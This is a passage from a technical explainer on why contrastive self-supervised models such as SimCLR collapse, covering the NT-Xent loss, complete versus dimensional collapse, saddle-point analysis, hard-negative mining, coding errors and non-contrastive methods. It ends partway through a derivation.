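# Why contrastive self-supervised models collapse, and how embedding size, augmentation and batch size affect it

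## What is contrastive self-supervised learning, and what does collapse mean?

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data, using a training signal that comes from the data itself. Contrastive methods make two altered copies of each input and train the network to produce similar outputs for those two copies and dissimilar outputs for copies of different inputs. The trained network is an encoder, which turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers that a simple classifier can use. Collapse usually means that these lists contain little or no information about the inputs. Either every input gets the same list, or the lists differ in far fewer ways than their length allows.

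Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google introduced SimCLR, a much-studied contrastive method for images, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR has few enough parts that we can follow a single image through it.

### One image through SimCLR

Take a photograph of a dog. SimCLR draws two random alterations, or augmentations, from the same family and applies each to the photograph, which gives two views. Under the default settings each view begins as a random crop covering between 8% and 100% of the picture's area, resized to 224 by 224 pixels and flipped left to right half the time. Then come the colours. With probability 0.8 the program shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue at random, and with probability 0.2 it removes colour altogether. Half of the views also get a blur. One view might show the dog's head in grey, the other the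 whole animal on a lawn of the wrong green. Together they form a positive pair. (The combination of cropping and colour distortion proved crucial in Chen and colleagues' tests.)

Both views pass through the same encoder, by default a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Its output for each view is a vector of 2,048 numbers, the representation $h$. A much smaller network, the projection head, then maps $h$ to a second vector, the embedding $z$:

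$$z = W^{(2)}\,\sigma\!\left(W^{(1)}h\right)$$

Here $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are matrices of learned weights, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. By default $z$ has 128 coordinates. Chen and colleagues use "128-dimensional latent space" to mean the space of $z$, though "latent size" could refer to either of the two sizes.

The loss, the number that training minimizes, depends on $h$ only through $z$. After training, users discard the projection head and keep the encoder. To test the encoder, they freeze it and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on $h$. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the default model classified 64.5% of test images correctly after 100 passes through the data. A run of 1,000 passes reached 69.3%.

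The other defaults are a batch of 4,096 images, a weight decay of $10^{-6}$, and the LARS optimiser, which keeps training stable at large batch sizes. The learning rate rises to 4.8 over the first ten passes through the data, then falls along a cosine curve. The list of defaults doesn't include the temperature, a setting in the loss, but 0.1 did best of the four values Chen and colleagues compared on ImageNet.

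A network can get better at matching views of the same image without learning a better representation. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, can cause this. It rescales each coordinate by its mean and spread over the batch. When training is split across many processors, both views of an image are on the same processor, and the statistics computed there leak information about which views belong together. The network can use this information to match pairs more accurately. Chen and colleagues prevented this by pooling the statistics across all processors.

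### The NT-Xent loss

SimCLR compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Length plays no part. The similarities enter a loss that Chen and colleagues named NT-Xent, for "normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy", a version of the more general InfoNCE loss. For a view $i$ whose positive partner is view $j$, it is

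$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\!\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbf{1}_{[k \neq i]}\,\exp\!\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

- $N$ is the number of images in the batch, so there are $2N$ views.
- $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the embeddings of views $i$, $j$ and $k$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that divides every similarity.
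- $\mathbf{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ equals 1 except when $k = i$, where it equals 0. It stops view $i$ from counting as a candidate match for itself.

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and we can read it as the probability of picking view $i$'s partner out of all the other views. The loss is small when that probability is near 1. SimCLR computes the loss in both directions, from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$, and averages over the batch.

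Each view therefore has $2N - 1$ candidates, of which one is the positive and $2(N-1)$ are negatives. The default batch of 4,096 images gives 8,192 views, each with 8,190 negatives. The negatives are all the views of other images in the batch, without any selection, so for a photograph of a dog, a photograph of another dog counts as a negative just as a photograph of a boat does.

Suppose a batch contains two images, a dog and a boat, with two views of each. The first view of the dog has similarity 0.9 to the other view of the dog, and 0.2 and 0.1 to the two views of the boat. With $\tau = 0.1$, the three exponentials are about 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, so the fraction is 0.999 and the loss is about 0.001. With $\tau = 1$, the same similarities give a fraction of only 0.51 and a loss of 0.67. The temperature thus determines how large a gap in similarity is needed to bring the loss close to zero.

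### Why matching positives is not enough

Suppose the loss had no negatives and rewarded only the similarity of positive pairs. A network could then ignore its input and output the same vector $c$ for every image. The two views of the dog would both get $c$, so their similarity would be $\mathrm{sim}(c, c) = 1$, the highest possible value, and the same would hold for the boat and every other image. Squared distance would also be at its minimum, $\lVert c - c\rVert^2 = 0$. The network would get the best possible score without learning anything. The denominator in NT-Xent penalises this solution, because a constant output makes every negative exactly as similar as the positive.

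Training does reach this collapsed solution when nothing prevents it. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) studied SimSiam, a method without negatives. It uses stop-gradient, which treats the output of one branch as a fixed target during each update. With stop-gradient, a linear probe on ImageNet reached 67.7% accuracy. When they removed it and changed nothing else, the loss fell quickly to its minimum of −1, the spread of the outputs across images went to zero, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

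Researchers knew of the danger long before SimCLR. The architecture goes back to *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (Bromley, Guyon and colleagues, 1994), which describes a signature checker for pen tablets. The network has two identical halves with shared weights, and it compares their outputs by taking the cosine between them. Training pushed the cosine towards 1 for two genuine signatures and towards −0.9 or −1 for a genuine signature and a forgery, so the method used dissimilar pairs from the beginning.

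The explicit warning came about a decade later, from a group at New York University working on face verification. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, pointed out that one might hope to train on pairs from the same person alone, but that this generally ends in a "catastrophic collapse" to a constant function. They added a term to the loss for pairs of different people. The year after, Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, gave the idea a form that many later papers cite as the start of contrastive learning:

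$$L = (1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\max(0,\, m - D)\right\}^2$$

$D$ is the distance between two outputs, and $Y$ is 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar pair. The first term pulls similar pairs together like a spring. The second pushes dissimilar pairs apart until the distance between them reaches the margin $m$, and has no effect beyond that. NT-Xent has no such cutoff, so every negative in the batch contributes to the loss, and the closest ones contribute most.

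One of Hadsell and colleagues' experiments already resembles SimCLR, with shifted copies of images in the role of augmented views. They took handwritten 4s and 9s and made copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. When they defined similar pairs by pixel distance alone, the network sorted the digits into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. When they also defined each digit as similar to its own shifted copies, the clusters merged and the network no longer grouped digits by position.

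### Complete and dimensional collapse

If embeddings had only three coordinates, each image would be a point inside a cube. In a healthy model, the points would fill the cube. Under complete collapse, they would all be at the same spot. Under dimensional collapse, different images would still have different positions, but all the points would lie on a line or a flat sheet. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, and *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) credits them with first illustrating dimensional collapse.

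With 128 coordinates nobody can look at the cube, so researchers use the covariance matrix. For $N$ outputs $z_1, \dots, z_N$ (here $N$ is the number of samples measured, not the batch size) with average $\bar z$, the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of this matrix, $C$, is

$$C_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_{ia} - \bar z_a)(z_{ib} - \bar z_b)$$

where $z_{ia}$ is coordinate $a$ of output $z_i$. The covariance matrix is a square table with one row and one column for each coordinate. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, or how widely its values scatter around their average. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much two coordinates rise and fall together.

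The singular values of $C$ summarise the table. Find the direction in which the cloud of points is most spread out; the variance along it is the first singular value. Among the directions at right angles to that one, find the most spread out again, and continue until the directions run out. Sorted from largest to smallest, these numbers are the spectrum. (Some papers take the singular values of the centred outputs themselves. Those are the square roots of the values described here, times a constant, so they fall to zero together.) For the cube, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate wherever the points are spread out at all, the cases look like this:

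| Where the points lie | Covariance matrix | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| All at one spot | every entry 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| On the cube's main diagonal | every entry 1 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Spread evenly, coordinates unrelated | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 1, 1, 1 |

The middle row is easy to mistake for the healthy case because each coordinate, taken alone, varies by the same amount in both. Only the off-diagonal entries or the spectrum show that the three coordinates are copies of one another.

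Hua and colleagues produced both failures on CIFAR-10, a small image collection, using only positive pairs. Their plain model, with 128-dimensional embeddings, collapsed completely. Its loss and average standard deviation were both 0.00, and a linear probe reached 35% accuracy. They then added batch normalisation to the output, which forces every coordinate to vary. The standard deviation rose to 1.00 and accuracy to 71%, but the average correlation between coordinates was 0.99. In a two-dimensional version of the experiment, the points had moved from a single spot onto a line. Normalisation that also removes correlations brought the correlation to 0.00 and accuracy to 84%.

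Complete collapse and dimensional collapse are worth treating separately because, in the experiment, the change that ended complete collapse did not end dimensional collapse. Complete collapse could still be called the limiting case of dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary along no directions instead of a few. It is also more sharply defined, since it means that the output is constant. Dimensional collapse means that the embeddings vary along far fewer directions than are available, and researchers have to decide how few count as collapse.

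Hua and colleagues used no negatives, so their result doesn't show whether contrastive models collapse in the same way. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 passes, collected the 128-dimensional embeddings of the validation images and plotted the spectrum on a logarithmic scale. Some of the singular values had dropped to zero, though the embeddings had not shrunk to a point. Bromley and colleagues may have seen something similar in the 1990s. They were surprised to find that half of the 76 outputs in one of their signature networks were redundant, and that 38 worked equally well.

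The choice of which vector to measure also matters. Jing and colleagues plot the spectrum of $z$, and a narrow spectrum there does not show that $h$, the vector people go on to use, has an equally narrow one.

### Other failures with similar names

Mode collapse is a problem in generative models, which produce images instead of encoding them. In a generative adversarial network, a generator turns random numbers into pictures, and mode collapse occurs when many different random inputs lead to the same picture or slight variants of it. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks, complete mode collapse is rare in practice, but partial mode collapse is common. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses "complete collapse", a term also applied to self-supervised models, for a generator that produces a single sample. Model collapse is a separate problem, which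 Xie and Hu (2026) define in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* as the decline of generative models over successive generations as more of their training data comes from earlier models.

Neural collapse is a different but related phenomenon that can be mistaken for dimensional collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) described it in ordinary supervised classifiers of three designs, trained on seven image datasets. As training continued after the classifiers had stopped making errors on the training set, the outputs for images of the same class drew together towards a single point, and the points for different classes moved as far apart as possible, at equal distances from one another. With $C$ classes, this arrangement occupies $C - 1$ directions. A ten-class network with 512 outputs would therefore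 have nine large singular values and the rest would be small, so someone who saw only the spectrum might diagnose dimensional collapse. However, the paper reports that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial noise improved during neural collapse.

The pattern is harmless in a classifier because the labels determine in advance which differences between images matter, so the classifier can drop the rest. A self-supervised encoder has no labels, and a later task may depend on the differences it dropped. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) documents such a case in a self-supervised method for graphs that uses no negatives. The outputs occupied many dimensions and varied a good deal from input to input, so neither definition of collapse applied. But they were constant within each hidden category, and the task needed the variation inside the categories.

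## Can a contrastive model end up giving every input the same output?

A contrastive model can give every input the same output, although the loss doesn't favor this. A constant output minimizes the loss of SimSiam without stop-gradient, but under NT-Xent it scores no better than guessing. The gradient vanishes there, however, so once a model reaches this state, further training may do little to move it out. Very large learning rates, training on only the hardest negatives and coding errors can all cause this collapse.

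### The loss at a constant output

Suppose every view gets the same embedding $c$. Every cosine similarity is then 1, for negatives as well as positives, so all $2N-1$ terms in the denominator of NT-Xent equal the numerator:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp(1/\tau)}{(2N-1)\exp(1/\tau)} = \log(2N-1)$$

The temperature cancels. With natural logarithms the loss is 6.24 for a batch of 256 images and 9.01 for SimCLR's default batch of 4,096. This is chance level, the loss of a model that gives all $2N-1$ candidates the same probability. (With one image per batch it is 0, because there are no negatives.)

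The value is the same if $c$ is the zero vector, because it depends only on the similarities being equal. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, but most code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes every similarity 0.

A model can have a loss near $\log(2N-1)$ without having collapsed. If 128-dimensional embeddings point in random directions, with no relation between the two views of an image, their cosine similarities scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1 and a large batch, the expected loss is about 0.4 above $\log(2N-1)$, even though the outputs are spread over the whole sphere.

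### A saddle, not a minimum

If we treat the embeddings for now as points that can move freely, the gradient on every embedding is zero when the model gives every input the same output. Every cosine similarity is then 1, its maximum, and a smooth function is flat at its maximum. Turning one of two parallel vectors by a small angle $\theta$ lowers their cosine by only about $\theta^2/2$. Small movements of the embeddings therefore change neither the similarities nor the loss to first order.

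When a contrastive model gives every input the same output, the pull towards the positive and the combined push from all the candidates are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the gradient is zero. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove this for any differentiable similarity in their paper on *REFINE*, a method for learning representations of journeys along a road network.

A zero gradient could mean a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, which is a point where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. To find out which, turn both views of each image by the same small angle, but choose a different angle for each image. The positive pairs stay at similarity 1, while the negatives drop below 1. The numerator stays the same, the denominator shrinks and the loss falls. If all the turns are in one plane and image $m$ turns by $\varepsilon a_m$, the loss for each of its views is approximately

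$$\ell_m \approx \log(2N-1) - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau(2N-1)}\sum_{n\neq m}(a_m-a_n)^2$$

The change is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is why the gradient doesn't show it. Now turn the second view of every image by the same angle and leave the first views where they are. Every positive pair drops below 1, but only half of the negatives do, and the loss rises. For a batch of two images, a dog and a boat, at a temperature of 0.1:

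| Position of the four embeddings | Loss |
|---|---|
| All identical | 1.099 |
| Both dog views 0.1 radians from both boat views | 1.066 |
| Both first views 0.1 radians from both second views | 1.116 |

The constant output is a saddle point of the loss when embeddings can move freely, though some papers call it a minimum. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón, 2025) proves that the gradient is zero when all embeddings are equal or lie on one line, and calls this state a "local optimum". *Preventing Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes (CLOP)* (2024) contains the same proof and uses the term "local minima". But the proof shows only that the gradient is zero, which is also true at a saddle. The difference matters in practice because a model at a minimum would return to it after a small disturbance, whereas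 at a saddle a disturbance in the right direction grows.

Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, reached a similar conclusion for a simple model with weights. Their encoder is a single matrix $W$, and their version of InfoNCE uses squared distance instead of cosine similarity. Near $W = 0$, where every input gets the output zero, the loss is approximately

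$$L \approx -\mathrm{Tr}\left(W A_0 W^{\top}\right)$$

$A_0$ is the covariance of the data before augmentation. The trace is positive whenever $W$ gives different outputs for some unaugmented inputs, so any such $W$ lowers the loss and the collapsed state is unstable. The expression doesn't depend on augmentation because the attraction between views cancels part of the repulsion.

Two changes to the model can turn the collapsed state into a true minimum. One is adding weight decay that is stronger than the variance of the data in every direction. The other is leaving the positive out of the denominator. Ziyin and colleagues call this variant NT-xent, although SimCLR's own denominator includes the positive. Leaving it out makes the cancellation incomplete, but the leftover term is divided by the number of training examples, so collapse would be stable only if the augmentation noise were enormous.

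The saddle argument also assumes that an encoder can move the two views of an image together. If the views share no information, the encoder can't do this, and the lowest loss it can reach is chance level.

### Why a network can stay there

The gradient on each weight is the gradient on the embeddings multiplied by that weight's effect on them. When the output is exactly the same for every input, the gradient on the embeddings is zero, so every weight gradient is zero too. This is true for every batch, so choosing batches at random, which often helps training leave a saddle point, doesn't help here. Only weight decay, leftover momentum and rounding errors still change the weights.

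Yang and colleagues also conclude that the contrastive term in their method, REFINE, may not provide the first signal to escape exact collapse. That signal comes from a second term, which trains a decoder to reconstruct each journey from its representation. When the representation is constant, the decoder reconstructs different journeys equally badly, but its errors differ between journeys, and training on those errors pushes the encoder to separate them. The proof requires that the decoder respond to its input and that the encoder be flexible enough to make this change.

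In practice, outputs are more often nearly constant than exactly constant. If they differ by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, the gradient on the embeddings is also of order $\varepsilon$, so training leaves the saddle slowly at first and then faster. Depth can slow the start further. Suppose two successive layers have both stopped passing on differences between inputs. Changing only one has no effect on the output. If both change by $\varepsilon$, the outputs separate by only about $\varepsilon^2$ and the loss falls by about $\varepsilon^4$.

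Dead units can leave a collapsed model unable to recover. The hidden units in SimCLR's projection head have zero output and zero slope whenever their input is negative, and a unit is dead if its input is negative for every image. If all the hidden units are dead, then $z = W^{(2)} \cdot 0 = 0$ for every image. Small changes to $W^{(1)}$ leave the units dead, and $z$ stays zero whatever $W^{(2)}$ is. Moving the points apart could still lower the loss, but no small change in the weights would do so. Batch normalisation before these units makes it unlikely that they are all dead because it centres their inputs on zero, though a learned offset can undo the centring.

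### Learning rates that are too high

A model can also collapse by taking steps that are too long. Li and colleagues argue that repulsion can cause collapse when it overshoots, contrary to the usual view that attraction between positives causes it.

They tested this without a network. They placed 50 random points in 50 dimensions, with each positive pair already merged into one point so that only repulsion remained, and ran gradient descent on the InfoNCE loss with a temperature of 0.1. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the points spread out and the singular values became more even. At a learning rate of 1, the points collapsed onto a single line, their average shifted a long way, and their variance shrank.

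The collapse probably happens because repulsion pushes each point away from a weighted average of the others, and that average is similar for all of them. A short step still separates the points, but a very long one adds almost the same large vector to each, so they all end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

Collapse onto a line is technically dimensional collapse, in its most extreme form. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the points can have at most two directions, which are opposite. If half the images point each way, and both views of each image point the same way, the loss at this temperature is almost exactly $\log(N-1)$. For 256 images that is 5.54, not far below the 6.24 that a constant output gives.

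Li and colleagues also derived a range of safe learning rates $\eta$, by requiring that one step should not lengthen the average embedding:

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2(1+M)}{2M}\right) \le \eta \le \frac{\tau}{2}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2(1+M)}{2M}\right)$$

- $M$ is the number of negatives for each view.
- $\sigma$ is the length of the shortest embedding before normalisation.
- $\tau/2$, the midpoint, is the rate they call optimal.

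For the simulation, the midpoint is 0.05. The paper does not give $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ was 1, the range is about 0.025 to 0.075, which correctly excludes a rate of 1 but also excludes 0.01 and 0.1, the two rates that worked. The range fits all three results only if $\sigma$ was between about 1.4 and 6.1.

Those larger values expose an error in the derivation. The range comes from the claim that one step multiplies the length of the average embedding by at most

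$$\left|1-\frac{2\eta}{\tau}\right|\cdot\frac{2M}{\sigma^2(1+M)}$$

At a learning rate of zero nothing moves, so the true factor is 1. But at that rate this expression is below 1 when $\sigma$ is above about 1.4, which would mean that the average shrinks without any step. The derivation wrongly applies the factor $1-2\eta/\tau$ to a whole sum, although the learning rate occurs in only one of its two terms. The simulation is still good evidence that very long steps can cause collapse, but the numerical limits are unreliable, especially the lower one, because a tiny step barely moves the average.

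The range would not transfer directly to SimCLR even if it were correct. The simulation summed the loss over points and moved the embeddings directly at each step, whereas SimCLR averages the loss and updates network weights, which affect all embeddings at once. SimCLR trains normally at its default learning rate of 4.8, which is 96 times $\tau/2$ at a temperature of 0.1.

Li and colleagues also trained real networks, using a ResNet-50 four times the usual width, batches of 1,024 and learning rates from 0.1 to 10. They report that models trained with the standard contrastive losses collapsed completely at a rate of 10 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their evidence is a fall in classification accuracy, which could also happen if training diverged without collapsing. Accuracy fell much less when they added a loss term, CLOP, which pulls the embeddings of labelled images in each class towards a fixed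 direction at right angles to those of the other classes. CLOP pushes the network away from a constant output, but it needs labels.

### Training on the hardest negatives

Reports of collapse to a single point are common for the triplet loss, an older relative of NT-Xent that usually relies on labels. Each training example has an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ from the same class and a negative $n$ from another class. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used it to train a face recognition system at Google:

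$$L = \max\left(0,\ \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2 + \alpha\right)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\alpha$ is a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. Most random triplets soon satisfy the margin and contribute nothing, so harder ones are more useful. In their experiments, which mostly used batches of around 1,800 faces, choosing the closest negative for each anchor could produce a collapsed model early in training. They switched to "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin.

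If the model gives every input the same output, the anchor's distances to the positive and the negative are both 0, so the loss equals the margin, 0.2. Early in training, the closest of many hundreds of negatives is often closer to the anchor than the positive is, so the loss is above 0.2. Shrinking all the distances then lowers the loss towards 0.2, and training moves towards collapse. Semi-hard negatives help because they give a loss below 0.2, which shrinking the distances would raise.

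Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, identified two further causes of collapse in networks that normalise their outputs to length 1. The first is that when the anchor and the negative almost coincide, the gradient pushes the negative almost straight along its own direction, and normalisation cancels nearly all of that movement. The gradient of NT-Xent vanishes at a constant output for the same reason. The second is that a weight change that moves the anchor towards its positive also tends to move nearby points the same way, including the negative, which should stay behind. In their simulations, the two effects together pushed the hardest triplets towards a state where all three points coincide. Training on the hardest negatives worked once they dropped the pull towards the positive whenever the negative was closer to the anchor, and only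 pushed the negative away.

Studies conflict on how often this collapse happens. Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem*, point out that FaceNet collapsed with batches in the thousands, while a later study used the hardest negatives in batches of 72 without collapse. The later study, *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017), is about recognising the same person in different camera images. Its explanation, which is plausible, is that the hardest example in a small batch is about as hard as a moderately hard one in a large batch.

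Its experiments support this. With a small network and the hardest negatives within each batch of 128, no run got stuck at any of the margins tested. When the search for hard examples extended beyond the batch, two of five settings ended in a bad solution, with a mean average precision (a retrieval score out of 100) of 16.6 and 32.0. The best setting of the same method scored 61.4. Xu and colleagues offer a theory of why hard negatives can work, but one of its main theorems assumes that the embeddings keep a minimum width in every direction, which already rules out collapse.

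The choice of distance can matter more than the batch. *Hard-Aware Point-to-Set Deep Metric for Person Re-identification* (2018) reports a mean average precision of 67.22 for the hard triplet loss with ordinary Euclidean distance, 0.58 with squared distance and 0.21 with a "smooth" distance. With ordinary distance, the force pushing two points apart is the same however close they are. With squared distance, the force fades to zero as the points meet, as it does with the smooth distance, which is quadratic near zero.

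The gradient of cosine similarity also shrinks as two embeddings converge, so NT-Xent only weakly pushes apart embeddings that nearly coincide. But SimCLR uses every negative in the batch rather than selecting the hardest. The triplet results therefore suggest that adding hard-negative selection to a contrastive method risks collapse, but they are only indirect evidence about SimCLR.

### Coding errors and numerical failure

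Some models collapse because the program does not compute the intended loss. Four mistakes are easy to make, and each leaves a different trace:

- If the code leaves out the denominator, only the attraction between positives remains. The loss falls to $-1/\tau$, or −10 at a temperature of 0.1, and a constant output achieves it.
- If a faulty mask removes all the negatives but keeps the positive in the denominator, the fraction is always 1. The loss is exactly 0 from the first step, and the network learns nothing from it.
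- If the code pairs each view with a view of some other image, the supposed positive has nothing to do with the anchor. This happens when one part of a program stores the views as all first views followed by all second views, and another part expects them to alternate. An encoder then has almost nothing to gain over chance level, and a constant output is close to optimal.
- If the data loader repeats a single image throughout the batch, the negatives are also views of that image, and the loss has no way to separate different images.

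Numerical overflow can also make a model give every input the same output, which can be mistaken for collapse. At a temperature of 0.01, a similarity of 1 requires computing $\exp(100)$, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the overflow begins at temperatures just below 0.1. Dividing infinity by infinity then gives "not a number" (NaN), which can spread to all the weights after one update. Every output is then NaN and, unlike in collapse, so is the loss. Standard library functions for this kind of loss avoid the overflow by subtracting the largest exponent from every exponent before computing the exponentials.

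Rounding can also hide small differences between outputs. In 16-bit arithmetic, the cosine of two vectors less than about 1.3 degrees apart rounds to 1. A model whose outputs all lie within that angle of each other would show a loss of exactly $\log(2N-1)$.

### How methods without negatives avoid the constant solution

Methods that use only positive pairs need some other protection against a constant output, and there are two main approaches.

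BYOL ("Bootstrap Your Own Latent") and SimSiam change the training process, but a constant output still gives the lowest possible loss. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, by Li, Efros and Pathak, describes the design the two methods share. One view of an input passes through an encoder, a projection head and a small extra network called the predictor. The other view passes through only an encoder and a projection head to produce a target for the predictor's output to match, and each update treats this target as fixed (stop-gradient). In SimSiam the two branches share their weights, while BYOL's target branch uses a slowly moving average of the other branch's weights. Because of the stop-gradient, updates no longer follow the steepest way down the loss, so training need not end at the constant solution.

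VICReg and Barlow Twins change the loss. VICReg adds a penalty when the standard deviation of any coordinate across the batch falls below a target, and another when coordinates vary together. Barlow Twins computes the correlations between the coordinates of one view's embeddings and those of the other's, then pushes the correlations between matching coordinates towards 1 and all others towards 0. A constant output has no variance, so it scores badly under both methods. However, the linear model of Ziyin and colleagues predicts complete collapse if VICReg's variance term has too little weight, which agrees with earlier experiments.

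LeJEPA, a 2025 method, counters both complete and dimensional collapse with a single term called SIGReg. The term projects the embeddings onto many random directions and penalises any direction in which their distribution differs from a standard bell curve. A constant output projects to a single value in every direction, and embeddings on a flat sheet project to a single value in directions perpendicular to the sheet, so SIGReg penalises both.

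Whether BYOL avoids collapse depends heavily on the settings. *Appendix for "Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with 'Bootstrap Your Own Latent' (BYOL)"*, by the AI company Imbue, reports that a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary gradient descent and no batch normalisation collapsed almost immediately and never recovered. Restoring batch normalisation only in the projection head and predictor prevented the collapse.

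Some runs without batch normalisation recovered from collapse. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a weight decay of $10^{-5}$, the outputs began to separate after about 100 passes through the data, though a linear probe reached only 56% accuracy. Imbue's explanation is that a few large weights had produced the constant output, and weight decay gradually reduced them. With the LARS optimiser, which SimCLR also uses, the network recovered quickly at a learning rate of 0.2 but did not recover at 0.1. LARS raises a layer's learning rate when its gradients are small, so a collapsed network can suddenly receive large updates.

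Small networks can collapse on large datasets even with the usual protections. Li, Efros and Pathak trained SimSiam on ImageNet and found that a linear probe reached 68.1% with a ResNet-50 but only 30.0% with a ResNet-18. The drop was much smaller for the contrastive method MoCo-v3, from 66.4% to 53.8%. SimSiam's collapse was dimensional rather than complete. When the ResNet-18 trained on at least 5% of ImageNet, about 80 of the 512 singular values of $h$ fell to zero, but with 1% of the data there was no collapse.

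Network size alone does not explain the result. A ResNet-34, which is deeper than a ResNet-18 but no wider at its output, did even worse, at 16.8%. A 26-layer network with 2,048 outputs and fewer weights than the ResNet-34 reached 61.7%. Mixing ordinary training with a schedule that presents the data as a stream raised the ResNet-18 to 48.3%.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, offer one explanation of why data that a network cannot fit might cause collapse. Their model has no network at all. It contains a point for each sample and a point for each class, and training reduces the squared distance between each sample and its class. If every sample belongs clearly to one class, the classes stay apart. Now suppose that a fraction $r$ of the samples are pulled towards all the classes at once. When the movement stops, the position $v_i$ of each class must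 satisfy

$$v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar v$$

where $\bar v$ is the average position of the classes. For any $r$ above zero, the only solution is $v_i = \bar v$, so all the classes end up at the same point. A small $r$ only delays this. Samples settle near their classes at a rate $\gamma$, while the classes merge at a rate of about $\gamma r$. If 5% of the samples are ambiguous, the merging is about 20 times slower than the initial learning.

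Real networks behaved similarly. When training on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues saw training accuracy rise quickly and then decline, even as the loss kept falling. Adding a linear projection and stop-gradient prevented the decline on the digits over 200 passes through the data. In the minimal model, the projection alone is not enough, because without stop-gradient training can still settle only at complete collapse. These results apply to a loss that does not push different inputs apart and has a minimum at a constant output. They do not predict the same slow collapse under NT-Xent, where a constant output is a saddle point.

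## Why do embeddings lose dimensions although negative pairs push them apart?

Negative pairs stop embeddings from meeting at one point, but embeddings can be far apart without varying in every direction. Jing and colleagues proposed two reasons a contrastive model loses directions. Augmentation can outweigh the differences between images along some directions, and a network with several layers can strengthen some directions much faster than others. Later work shows that the augmentation explanation fails in the simple model they used, though it can hold when embeddings have a fixed length. The difference in growth rates has better support, but it makes weak directions grow more slowly without eliminating them.

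### The SimCLR spectrum

Jing and colleagues plotted the singular value spectrum for SimCLR after 100 passes through ImageNet. About 30 of the 128 values had become tiny compared with the rest, according to Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), a blog post by two of the paper's authors. The embeddings therefore varied appreciably in about 98 directions.

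Repulsion between negative pairs favours using every available direction, but only slightly. Suppose the embeddings of different images are spread evenly over a sphere, the temperature is 0.1 and the batch is large. Using 98 directions instead of 128 then raises the loss by only about 0.12, whereas a constant output gives a loss of 9.01 at SimCLR's default batch size. Because the increase is so small, other features of training can easily determine how many directions the model uses.

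### Augmentation against data in one linear layer

The simplest model has a single layer of weights and no projection head, so $z = Wx$. Augmentation adds random noise to each input, which gives two views $x_i$ and $x_i'$ with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_i'$. The loss is InfoNCE with squared distance in place of cosine similarity:

$$L=-\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2/2)}{\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2/2)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2)}$$

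Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the share of the denominator that comes from negative $j$, and $\alpha_{ii}$ the share that comes from the positive. Close negatives have large shares. If the distance to negative $j$ grows, the loss falls at a rate proportional to $\alpha_{ij}$. If the distance to the positive grows, the loss rises at a rate proportional to $1-\alpha_{ii}$. Half the squared distance between $Wx_i$ and $Wx_j$ has gradient $W(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^{\top}$ with respect to the weights. Adding everything up, gradient descent with very small steps gives

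$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX$$

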